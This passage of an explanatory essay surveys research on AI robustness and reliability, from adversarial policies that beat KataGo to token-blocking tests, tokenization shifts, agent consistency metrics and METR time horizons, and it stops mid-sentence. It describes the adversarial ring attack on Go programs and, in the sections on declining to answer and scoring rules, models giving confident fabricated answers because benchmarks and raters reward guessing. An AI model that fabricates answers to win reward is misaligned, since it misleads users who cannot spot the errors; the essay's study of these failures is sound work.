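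### A superhuman player that loses to a weak one

All these models still make ordinary mistakes, so one could argue that they are not capable enough yet. The board game Go is a good test of this argument because the best programs play far better than any person, the rules allow only a limited set of moves, and the programs learn by playing against an opponent who is trying to win.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The opponent won 97% of games against a 2022 version of KataGo, although it otherwise played so badly that amateurs could beat it. The opponent led KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small enemy group. KataGo wrongly evaluated the ring as safe, then lost the ring and the game. One of the researchers learned the tactic and beat several superhuman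 programs without a computer's help.

KataGo chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Search is measured in visits, and KataGo needs about 64 per move to play at a superhuman level. The 97% figure is for 4,096 visits. More search makes a program stronger and generally lowered the attackers' win rates, but the attack could still win when KataGo used ten million visits.

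### Three attempts at a repair

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to defend KataGo against such attacks. KataGo's developer had already adopted the first. From December 2022, he started a small share of the program's training games, eventually a few tenths of a percent, from positions that showed the ring attack. For the second, the researchers alternated between training an opponent to beat KataGo and training KataGo to beat that opponent, for nine rounds. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas, with a transformer and trained a new program from scratch.

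They judged each defence by training fresh opponents against the finished program.

| Program | Opponent | Visits by the program | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with added positions | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with added positions | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
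| KataGo, May 2024, with more added positions | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Opponent from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Newly trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Same new attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer program | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. KataGo with the added positions never lost to the original opponent, and the newly trained attack on the nine-round version nearly always failed once KataGo searched more. But each program lost a large share of its games to some new opponent, and the attackers generally needed much less computation than the defender. The new attack without a ring took 6% as much computation to train as the program it beat, and the newly trained ring attack took less than 5%.

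Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, with a different shape or group of stones inside it. People hardly notice these differences and can defend against every version equally well. KataGo seems to have learned to handle individual variations without learning the general idea, much as the language models learned to ignore gibberish at the end of a text but not at the start.

### Why capability and retraining both fell short

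The Go results are strong evidence against the idea that enough capability brings reliability by itself. KataGo plays extremely well in the positions that normal games produce, but it had little experience of the positions its attackers created, and its superhuman strength elsewhere didn't compensate. A perfect player would never lose this way, but that is little help in deciding whether to trust a program that is better than every human but not perfect.

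Training may still matter more than capability, because the failed defences kept KataGo's basic training method, self-play, in which the program learns from games against itself. They only added examples of attacks to the training or changed the network. A program that plays only itself is unlikely to discover its blind spots, because its opponent shares them. Since the transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, though they can't rule out a more general problem with neural networks. They suggest, but didn't try, training against a varied population of opponents, which could test the explanation.

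More adversarial training might also work. KataGo learned to beat any fixed attack with fairly little computation. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program completely, if someone found a way to produce them with less computation. They didn't test whether a larger network would carry a defence over to new variations more easily, as the larger language models did to some extent.

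Process could help in ways that these experiments did not test. The attackers could practise without limit against a fixed copy of each program. A company that offers its model as an online service can limit suspicious use, or update the model while an attacker is still learning. Tseng and colleagues propose such updates as a possible defence. These measures work best before anyone finds a successful attack, because a person who already knows one needs only a single game to use it. A human expert reproduced several of the attacks on the defended programs by hand.

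## Language models compared by size and by post-training

Howe and colleagues had no chat models without safety training, so they couldn't check whether that training explained why larger chat models were harder to attack. Several developers now release language models in a range of sizes, each as both a base model and a post-trained one, so researchers can vary size and post-training separately.

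### Blocking a model's preferred words

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and, in the simplest setup, chooses the most probable one. Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding-Level Taboo*, tested what happens when that token is unavailable. Whenever a model was about to begin a new word, they blocked its one, two, four or eight most probable tokens, so it had to use the most probable one left. They did not block tokens in the middle of words, because doing so produced broken words and cut accuracy on mathematics problems to 5% or less.

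The model then has to continue reasoning from sentences it would not have produced on its own. Kamijo and colleagues argue that system prompts, safety rules and fixed output formats also shift models away from their usual wording in ordinary use. That is plausible, but such constraints rarely affect every word, so the test is much harsher than ordinary use.

The main results are for GSM8K, a set of multi-step grade-school math problems. For each model, the researchers took the problems it normally solved and measured the share it still solved under blocking. The table gives this share for the Qwen2.5 family with only the top token blocked.

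| Parameters | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 6% | 6% |
| 7 billion | 8% | 48% |
| 32 billion | 59% | 93% |
| 72 billion | 39% | 85% |

Going from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters added 2 points for the base models and 42 for the post-trained ones. Post-training added nothing at 0.5 billion parameters and 40 points at 7 billion. At these sizes, neither factor helped much without the other. The 32-billion-parameter base model kept 59%, so size did help without post-training at that scale, but the post-trained version kept far more.

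Whether size or post-training looks more important also depends on how many tokens are blocked. With one token blocked, the 32-billion-parameter base model did better than the post-trained 7-billion-parameter model (59% against 48%). With eight blocked, the base model did much worse (13% against 30%), while the post-trained 32-billion model kept 74%.

The 7-billion-parameter base model's 8% is surprisingly low, since the 3-billion and 14-billion base models kept 23% and 52%, and it may exaggerate the effect of post-training at that size. The 72-billion models also did unexpectedly worse than the 32-billion ones. Most sizes were tested on only 100 problems, and the share counts only the problems a model could already solve, which were few for the smallest models.

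That also means models of different sizes faced different problems, so Kamijo and colleagues warn that the shares are not comparable across sizes. The problems a small model solved are probably easier on average, which should help it, but it may also have solved some of them only narrowly. Both size and post-training still raised plain accuracy under blocking.

Another possible objection is that blocking disturbs post-trained models less. Kamijo and colleagues measured the disturbance at each blocked word as

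$$\Delta S = \log_2 \frac{P(\text{preferred token})}{P(\text{forced token})}$$

If a model gives its most likely token a probability of 80% and the forced token 10%, the disturbance is 3 bits. In the Qwen, OLMo and Gemma families, the disturbance per word was larger for post-trained models than for base models, because post-trained models concentrate more probability on their most likely token. They still solved more of the problems, so their advantage can't be due to a milder test.

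Post-training did not help every family equally. With one token blocked, it raised the share of ordinary accuracy kept from 25% to 90% for Gemma-3 (12 billion parameters) and from 15% to 45% for OLMo-2 (7 billion), but only from 14% to 16% for Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The smaller Llama model often fell into repetitive loops or never reached a final answer, and a longer output limit didn't fix this. Post-training did help Llama at 70 billion parameters, raising the share from 36% to 75%. The developers' post-training recipes probably matter, but the comparison can't show which part of a recipe helps.

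### Where neither size nor post-training helped

The same test gave very different results on other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, nearly every model scored zero under blocking. A writer who can't use "total" can write "sum", but Python has no synonym for "return". Blocking therefore removed words the models needed to answer, so the scores are weak evidence about the models.

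Models also fell to around the level of guessing on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, even with 72 billion parameters. Each answer is a single letter, so blocking the model's first choice forces it to pick another. On TriviaQA, which asks for facts, performance declined gradually at every size, and post-training made little difference. With one token blocked, the two versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model kept 53% and 45% of their performance.

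So the large benefit in the table applies to multi-step reasoning, where a model can recover from an awkward sentence by finding another way to continue. It is not evidence that post-training makes models more robust in general.

### Unusual tokens

Tokenisation, the step that splits text into tokens before a model reads it, can also produce unfamiliar inputs. The word "time" might normally be one token, but it could be split into "ti" and "me", or into four letters, using tokens in the model's vocabulary. Developers train models almost entirely on the standard split, so any other split is out of distribution even though the text is identical.

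In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) gave models test questions in 27 languages, with the text split into tokens in randomly chosen ways. The table shows the loss, which is the percentage by which a model's score fell, for three sizes of Qwen3.

| Parameters | Reading questions, ordinary score | Loss | Mathematics, ordinary score | Loss |
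|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 47.6 | 14.6% | 44.3 | 21.1% |
| 8 billion | 58.1 | 12.0% | 45.9 | 19.9% |
| 14 billion | 65.3 | 10.8% | 45.3 | 16.2% |

Larger models' scores fell less on both tests. On the mathematics test, the models' ordinary scores were almost the same, so higher capability on the test can't explain the smaller loss. Size seems to have helped in some other way. In the image classifiers studied by Miller and colleagues, by contrast, size improved robustness only as much as it improved ordinary accuracy.

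Model family mattered more than size. Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters lost 24.4% on the reading questions and 27.5% on mathematics, about 12 and 8 points more than the Qwen model of the same size. Within Qwen, going from 4 to 14 billion parameters reduced the losses by only 4 and 5 points. Averaged over six tests, the Llama and Qwen models had nearly equal ordinary scores (63.9 and 64.7), but Llama lost twice as much. The difference may come from their training, their vocabularies, or how much text each model saw in each language, but Ghosh and Jyothi don't separate these.

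They also tried to make a model less sensitive to how text is split by fine-tuning it on English science questions split in many different ways. The model became more accurate but no less sensitive. With 30 versions of each question, accuracy rose from 71.8% to 74.8% on random splits and from 78.3% to 81.8% on the standard split, and the relative loss hardly changed (8.5% before and 8.6% after). Training on 30 identical copies of each question with the standard split produced most of the same gain in accuracy and a slightly larger relative loss, 9.4%.

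### Objects that models overlook

Results for vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, show no clear benefit from size. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell if a picture contained a given object. The categories were common ones, such as people and vehicles, but in the out-of-distribution pictures the object was inconspicuous or had an unusual form. Accuracy was usually 20 to 30 percentage points lower on the hardest group than on ordinary pictures. OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 92% to 65%. Qwen2-VL, with only 7 billion parameters, fell from 91% to 67%, and Llama-3.2-Vision, with 11 billion, fell from 93% to 66%.

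These models come from different families and differ in much besides size, so the comparison can't rule out a benefit from size. The researchers picked objects that two existing models, CLIP and BLIP-2, matched poorly to the picture. Some of the tested systems use CLIP to process images, so they may have the same weaknesses that the benchmark selects for. If the part of a model that processes images misses an object, adding parameters to the part that handles language may not help the model recognize it.

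Asking models to reason step by step raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini on the hardest pictures from 64% to 73%, but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy even on ordinary ones, from 92% to 78%.

### Fine-tuning on altered prompts

Fine-tuning had a very large effect on programming models. In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) altered the descriptions of programming problems with typos, synonyms and rephrasings. They fine-tuned six base models of 1 to 7 billion parameters (two were the same model at different numerical precision) on about 30,000 instructions with answers, either original or altered. The table shows averages over the models.

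| Fine-tuning data | Original prompts | Altered prompts | Average relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.1% | 6.2% | 78% |
| Original instructions | 30.9% | 26.3% | 13% |
| Altered instructions | 29.9% | 26.8% | 8% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning, which included no altered prompts. Training on altered prompts raised accuracy on them by only another half point and lowered accuracy on original prompts by one point. The relative loss after this training was therefore smaller partly because accuracy on the original prompts was lower to begin with, the same effect that made adversarial training look good on some image tests.

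Before fine-tuning, the larger models lost more. StarCoder lost 80% with 1 billion parameters and 85% with 3 billion, and the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama lost 89%. After ordinary fine-tuning, the smaller StarCoder lost 16% and the larger one 7%. This looks like the Qwen2.5 results, where size helped more after post-training. But Liu and colleagues updated all the parameters of the smaller StarCoder and only added a small set of new ones to the larger, so size was not the only difference.

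### Imitation and trial and error

Post-training methods include supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it produces its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu et al., 2025) compared the two on a card game and a navigation task whose rules changed after training. In the card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Reinforcement learning improved performance under the new rules, and supervised fine-tuning made it worse.

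The title overstates the evidence. Reinforcement learning in these experiments started from a model that had already had some supervised fine-tuning, which it needed to produce answers in a usable format. The supervised examples also always stated the same card rule, so a model could imitate them perfectly without using the rule. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) tested this explanation on the same kind of card game and found that supervised models did much better on new instructions if the instructions had varied during training.

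The code results are also hard to reconcile with the idea that supervised fine-tuning only teaches memorisation, since fine-tuning on unaltered instructions made models far more robust to altered ones. The kind of shift may explain the difference. A misspelled programming problem still has the same correct answer, so a habit learned in training remains useful, but when a king's value changes from 10 to 13, the old habit produces a wrong answer. Whether supervised fine-tuning helps or harms therefore seems to depend on the method itself, how varied its examples are, and whether the shift changes the correct answer.

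### When models stopped declining to answer

A wrong answer does less damage if the user can tell that the model doesn't know. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) reported in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* that larger size and post-training had made this harder to tell. They studied 32 models released between 2020 and 2023: ten of OpenAI's GPT models, ten of Meta's LLaMA models and twelve from BLOOM, an open scientific project. The LLaMA and BLOOM models included nine pairs in which both models were the same size but only one had post-training.

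The tasks were adding numbers, unscrambling anagrams, naming cities near a given place, answering science questions and rearranging information, such as extracting the domain from an email address. The researchers asked each question in 15 natural wordings and sorted the answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant (the model didn't answer the question). They also asked people how hard the questions were and whether they could spot the models' mistakes.

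Larger, post-trained models gave more correct answers and were less sensitive to wording. But they tended to give plausible wrong answers to questions that early models had often avoided, and people checking the answers often missed the errors. The models also made some mistakes at almost every level of difficulty, even the easiest levels. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions. A user who sees a model add two 50-digit numbers will reasonably trust it to add 3913 and 92, but it may get that sum wrong.

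Some of the fall in avoidance came from models learning to answer questions at all, which makes it less alarming. The category included text that happened not to answer the question, such as when a base model continued an addition problem with another addition problem, and such text doesn't show that the model recognised the limits of its knowledge. The change still mattered to users, who can see that an irrelevant reply is useless but may believe a wrong number stated confidently.

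Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024) collected other objections from outside experts. Andreas Kaltenbrunner pointed out that anagrams and long additions are particularly difficult for language models and that few people use the models for such tasks. Pablo Haya noted that the journal had received the article in June 2023, so the models it tested were already dated. He tried some of the article's examples on o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering, and saw a significant improvement where GPT-4 had failed.

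In a follow-up document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues gave examples of the same problems in o1-preview and three other models from 2024. o1-preview correctly unscrambled "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". On some of the hardest questions, the o1 models reasoned for more than 100 seconds and then gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Both sides relied on selected examples, which show that newer models could succeed or fail but not how often. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the 2024 findings are mainly of historical interest. The improvement in stability is consistent with the more recent experiments, in which larger and post-trained models often handled disturbances better.

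### Why scoring rules reward guessing

Language models were still guessing in 2025. In May, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with about 600 billion parameters, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Their paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gives separate explanations for why pretraining produces such errors and why post-training fails to remove them.

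For pretraining, Kalai and colleagues relate writing to the easier task of judging whether a statement is valid. Any base model can serve as a judge: it accepts a statement if it gives it more than a certain probability. Suppose the judge sees valid statements and random errors in equal numbers and is wrong at rate $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$. The rate at which the model writes errors then satisfies

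$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $|V|/|E|$ is the number of possible valid statements divided by the number of possible errors, and $\delta$ measures a mismatch in the model's probabilities that is normally small after pretraining. A birthday question has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the ratio is tiny. Birthdays also follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that was missing from its training data, however many parameters it has. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

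A model could still avoid these errors by answering "I don't know". Post-training could teach it to do so, but most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being correct earns $p$ points on average, while declining to answer earns zero, so guessing never scores lower than declining.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and would guess right on a quarter of the rest. The one that declines when unsure scores 60. The one that always guesses scores 70, and gives 30 wrong answers. If a test instead deducted *c* points for each wrong answer, the expected score from guessing would be $p-c(1-p)$, so a model should answer only when

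$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If each wrong answer loses one point, the guesser's score falls to 40 and the cautious model scores higher. If each wrong answer loses three points, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change the scoring of the main benchmarks. They think a few extra tests for false statements wouldn't be enough while all the prominent benchmarks still reward guessing. Developers tune and select models to do well on these benchmarks, and may also use the same right-or-wrong scoring as the reward in reinforcement learning. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A reward model trained on their choices can then score a convincing fabrication above an admission of ignorance.

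The argument shows that there is an incentive to guess, but not how much of the guessing in released models it causes. Kalai and colleagues also cite studies in which post-training on human feedback reduced false statements, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. A direct test would be to train the same base model twice, with and without a penalty for wrong answers, and compare the two on unfamiliar questions. The scoring rule should matter most on those questions, because a model that is nearly always right gains little by declining to answer under either rule.

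## AI agents whose accuracy rose faster than their reliability

An AI agent acts on its own answers, for example by issuing a refund or changing a booking, so its mistakes can do damage before anyone checks them. Agents have become much more accurate since 2024, but Rabanser and colleagues found that their reliability had improved only slightly.

### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

The study used two benchmarks to test 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent serves simulated airline customers and succeeds only if the booking database ends up in the correct state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26.

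Every agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. Where possible, the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in a model's choice of words, which left small differences from sources such as rounding and server load. Reasoning models don't offer that option, so they ran with their developers' default settings.

The researchers then changed the conditions in three ways. They had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rewrite the instructions as a hurried user might type them, with typos and abbreviations. They made some tool calls fail. They also changed the format of data and tools, so that "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM" or the field "flight_number" became "flightNumber". These are small distribution shifts that leave the task unchanged.

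After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its own result from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record for broken rules. All the models used the same scaffold on each benchmark, which makes the comparison fairer, but a different scaffold might have given different results. The two benchmarks also cover only a small part of what agents do.

### How the study scores reliability

The scheme has four dimensions: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The main measure of consistency is whether repeated attempts at a task have the same outcome. If $T$ is the number of tasks and $p_t$ the share of attempts at task $t$ that succeed, outcome consistency is

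$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t-1)^2$$

A task counts as 1 if the agent always solves it or always fails it, and as 0 if the agent solves it half the time. If two agents both succeed 60% of the time, every task counts as 1 for the agent that always succeeds on the same tasks, and as less than 1 for the agent that succeeds at random on every task.

| | Same tasks every time | At random on every task |
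|---|---|---|
| Average success | 60% | 60% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |
| Average chance of five successes in five attempts | 60% | about 8% |
| Average chance of at least one success in five | 60% | about 99% |

These are long-run values. With only five attempts per task, the random agent would score about 0.23 on average, because luck makes some tasks look steadier than they are. Rabanser and colleagues corrected their calculation of outcome consistency after readers found a mistake in an earlier preprint, so figures quoted from that version may be wrong. Their full consistency score also covers how similar the agent's actions are across attempts and how much its costs vary.

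Robustness is accuracy under changed conditions divided by accuracy under normal ones, with a maximum of 1:

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{changed}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{normal}}},\,1\right)$$

An agent that falls from 70% to 63% when users rephrase their requests scores 0.9.

Predictability concerns whether the agent's confidence is a good guide to its success. If $c_i$ is its stated confidence on task $i$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $y_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the score is

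$$P = 1-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

Suppose an agent succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated because its stated confidence matches its success rate, but a user can't tell which results to check. It scores 0.79. Another agent with the same success rate reports 95% confidence when it succeeds and 30% when it fails. It scores 0.97 because it has good discrimination: its confidence separates successes from failures.

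Safety combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how serious the violations are:

$$S = 1-P(\text{violation})\times E[\text{severity}\mid\text{violation}]$$

Severity ranges from 0.25 for low to 1 for high. An agent that commits a disastrous violation on 1% of tasks still scores 0.99 on safety, and averaging this with other scores would hide the problem further, so the researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability score and report it separately.

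### What improved and what did not

Accuracy rose steadily on both τ-bench and GAIA, but overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. One possible reason for the difference is that τ-bench gives an agent a fixed set of tools, while GAIA requires it to navigate the open web.

Calibration improved most clearly, especially in Anthropic's Claude models, but every agent was still overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination improved somewhat on τ-bench but stagnated or got worse on GAIA. The improvement on τ-bench started from a very low level. For most models there, setting aside low-confidence results worked no better than setting aside random ones.

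Faulty test tasks also distort these scores. An agent that solves a task correctly and reports high confidence will look overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Accuracy and predictability were better on the 26 verified airline tasks than on the full set of 50, but consistency and robustness didn't reliably improve, so the faulty tasks don't explain the low consistency.

Newer agents broke far fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. GPT-4o, which can make mistakes, rated most violations as low or moderate in severity.

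Outcome consistency stayed low for all the models. The agents tended to choose the same types of action on each attempt but in a different order, and their costs on GAIA varied widely.

Most agents did nearly as well as usual when tools failed or changed format, so these tests barely distinguished between models. The faults may have been too mild. The test software interfered with 20% of tool calls, but in the paper's pseudocode it retries each of these calls up to three times, with a 30% chance of success on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. At those rates, the agent would see an error on only about 2% of all calls. The researchers acknowledge that their tests left out larger changes, such as a new version of a tool or a reorganised database.

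Rewording the instructions had a larger effect, which varied widely between models. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. A slight misreading does less harm on τ-bench, where only a few sequences of actions are possible, than on GAIA, where it can lead the agent to run a different web search. Some of the loss could also come from errors in the rewording. GPT-4o, which reworded the instructions, was told to keep every detail, but the paper describes checks only for leftover formatting and very short texts.

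The dimensions of reliability improved unevenly, but they should have improved together if general capability raised reliability directly. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that calibration and safety improved because developers trained for them, though they can't confirm it. Capability may instead help calibration more than it helps consistency, so the pattern fits an effect of training but doesn't establish one.

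### Why smaller models can look more consistent

Larger models generally did better on calibration, robustness and safety, but smaller ones were often as consistent or more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between attempts because they have more ways to solve a task. *Key Findings*, the Princeton researchers' summary of the project, concludes that scaling alone will not solve the reliability problem.

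The formula for outcome consistency suggests another explanation, because regular failure scores as high as regular success. An agent with a 10% chance of success on every task scores 0.64, the same as an agent with a 90% chance, while an agent with a 50% chance scores 0. A model can therefore become less consistent just by starting to solve tasks that it used to fail. Some models in the study were more consistent on GAIA's hardest questions, probably because they nearly always failed them.

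The comparison is also an imperfect test of size because it sorts models by product tier, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o mini against GPT-4 Turbo, and gives no parameter counts. The reasoning models also kept their default randomness, while most of the small ones didn't. Reasoning models were more reliable overall, but not significantly more consistent on τ-bench. The results show that larger models aren't automatically more consistent, but they are weak evidence that size itself makes agents erratic.

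### Newer models over twenty attempts

Five attempts are too few to distinguish a task that an agent always solves from one it solves nine times out of ten. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking, updating an insurance claim or granting an employee access to software. Automatic checks passed an attempt only if the company's records ended up in the correct state, with no extra changes.

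*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) measures capability by average success and reliability by the share of tasks solved on every attempt. The table gives both for three of the models. Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B are open-weight models, so anyone can download their parameters.

| Model | Average success | Solved on all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
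| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5's average success rate was about 9 percentage points higher than Kimi-K3's, but the share of tasks it solved on all 20 attempts was about 30 points higher. Some of the larger gap may follow from the higher average, because a small advantage on each attempt compounds over 20 attempts. The models come from different developers, so the comparison can't show whether training, size or some other feature accounts for the rest.

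Claude Opus 5 is also much closer to the agent that always solves the same tasks than to the one that succeeds at random. If it had a 66.5% chance on every task, it would succeed 20 times in a row on about 3 tasks in 10,000. It actually did so on 47.5% of tasks, so a company could in principle identify the tasks it handles dependably and give it only those. The company would have to check more than the agent's own reports, because many failed attempts ended normally after the agent had made valid changes to the records.

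Some of the variation between attempts may come from the simulated customer. It always opened with the same request, but its later replies could vary, so the agent may have failed some attempts because the conversation went slightly differently. An agent would face at least that much variation in real use.

Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) states that a gap between occasional and regular success can be a reason to try reinforcement learning, but that it neither predicts nor limits what a model will achieve afterwards. Li and colleagues found that reinforcement learning in their simulated businesses made agents competitive with leading models on the benchmark. This is evidence for the value of training, though the agents were trained and tested in the same kind of simulated business.

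An agent can also be consistently wrong. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave 13 agents three attempts at each multi-stage analytical task. In the "divert" category, 11 of the agents never got a task right on all three attempts, and the best agent did so on 11% of tasks. The failures recurred when the agents tried the same tasks again. In the "stop" category, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got each task right either on all three attempts or on none. Repeated failures would raise a consistency score as much as repeated successes, so the score means little without an accuracy figure.

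### Whether enough capability would make agents reliable

Further gains in capability might still make agents reliable without separate effort. Rabanser and colleagues doubt this will happen soon, because researchers keep introducing harder benchmarks as agents improve, so accuracy stays well short of perfect.

The case for capability has some support in data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its main measure, the time horizon. METR first estimates how long each software task takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the length of the task:

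$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h_{50})^{b}}$$

$t$ is the time a person needs to complete the task, $h_{50}$ is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and $b$ determines how quickly success declines on longer tasks. The 80% horizon is the length at which the curve predicts 80% success. It is always shorter than $h_{50}$ because the model has to succeed more often.

tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread, quotes METR's results for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Its 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, while its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes. The best earlier models had reached 20 minutes at 80%. By the spring of 2026, METR's chart put the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at about 4 hours, according to Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. That is nearly ten times GPT-5's figure in about nine months. METR enlarged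 its set of tasks and corrected an error in its method during that period, so the growth rate is approximate.

More capable models do seem to succeed more often on tasks of a given length. If a model's time horizons were all ten times as long as GPT-5's and the curve kept its shape, the model would succeed on a 25-minute task about 96% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-5. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the trends in the 50% and 80% horizons as very similar and predicts the same for higher success rates.

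Reliability may also be part of what these capability scores measure. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. On a 100-step task, an agent that has a 99% chance of getting each step right and cannot recover from errors succeeds only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. Making individual steps more reliable would therefore also raise the agent's measured capability.

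But an 80% horizon averages over tasks, so the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Horizons could grow because agents became more consistent on individual tasks or because they solved a larger fixed set of tasks. METR also does not test whether results change when the wording or tools do.

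Most unsupervised work also requires a success rate well above 80%. If GPT-5's curve held at 99%, its horizon there would be about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result substantially.

The newest horizon estimates are also uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and it acknowledged in January that even its enlarged set had relatively few tasks the latest models couldn't do (METR, 2026). In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder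 to measure.

The human completion times used to calculate the time horizons are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the horizons' growth rate is better established than their length.

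Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether equal multiples of task length represent equal progress. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that took people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for the systems as tasks that took 30 minutes. The tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours raised difficulty much more. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes falls between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty changes little with task length, so a small change in success rate can move the horizon a long way. Most of the later growth to 4 hours is above that range and probably reflects real improvement.

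### From benchmark tasks to real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike most professional work. Moving from these tasks to professional work is a distribution shift, and agents seem to perform much worse after it. Naam cites data from inside AI companies in which models reached 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools.

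The difference between 16 minutes and 4 hours on METR's chart may exaggerate the loss. METR's times come from people with little or no previous knowledge of the project, and Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times faster, which could cut a 4-hour METR task to 24 minutes. Naam also gives a larger gap at OpenAI, a factor of 33, but this compares the company's data with a projection for newer models rather than a measured horizon.

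METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they do substantially worse when evaluators judge their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. A developer who relies only on automatic scores could therefore overestimate how well an agent, however capable, will do in a real project.

### Consistent and random errors

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examines whether larger models fail in more predictable ways. It divides a model's error on a question into a consistent part, bias, which is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and a random part, variance, which is how much its answers differ from that average when it attempts the same question repeatedly.

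$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

They call the random share of the total error-incoherence:

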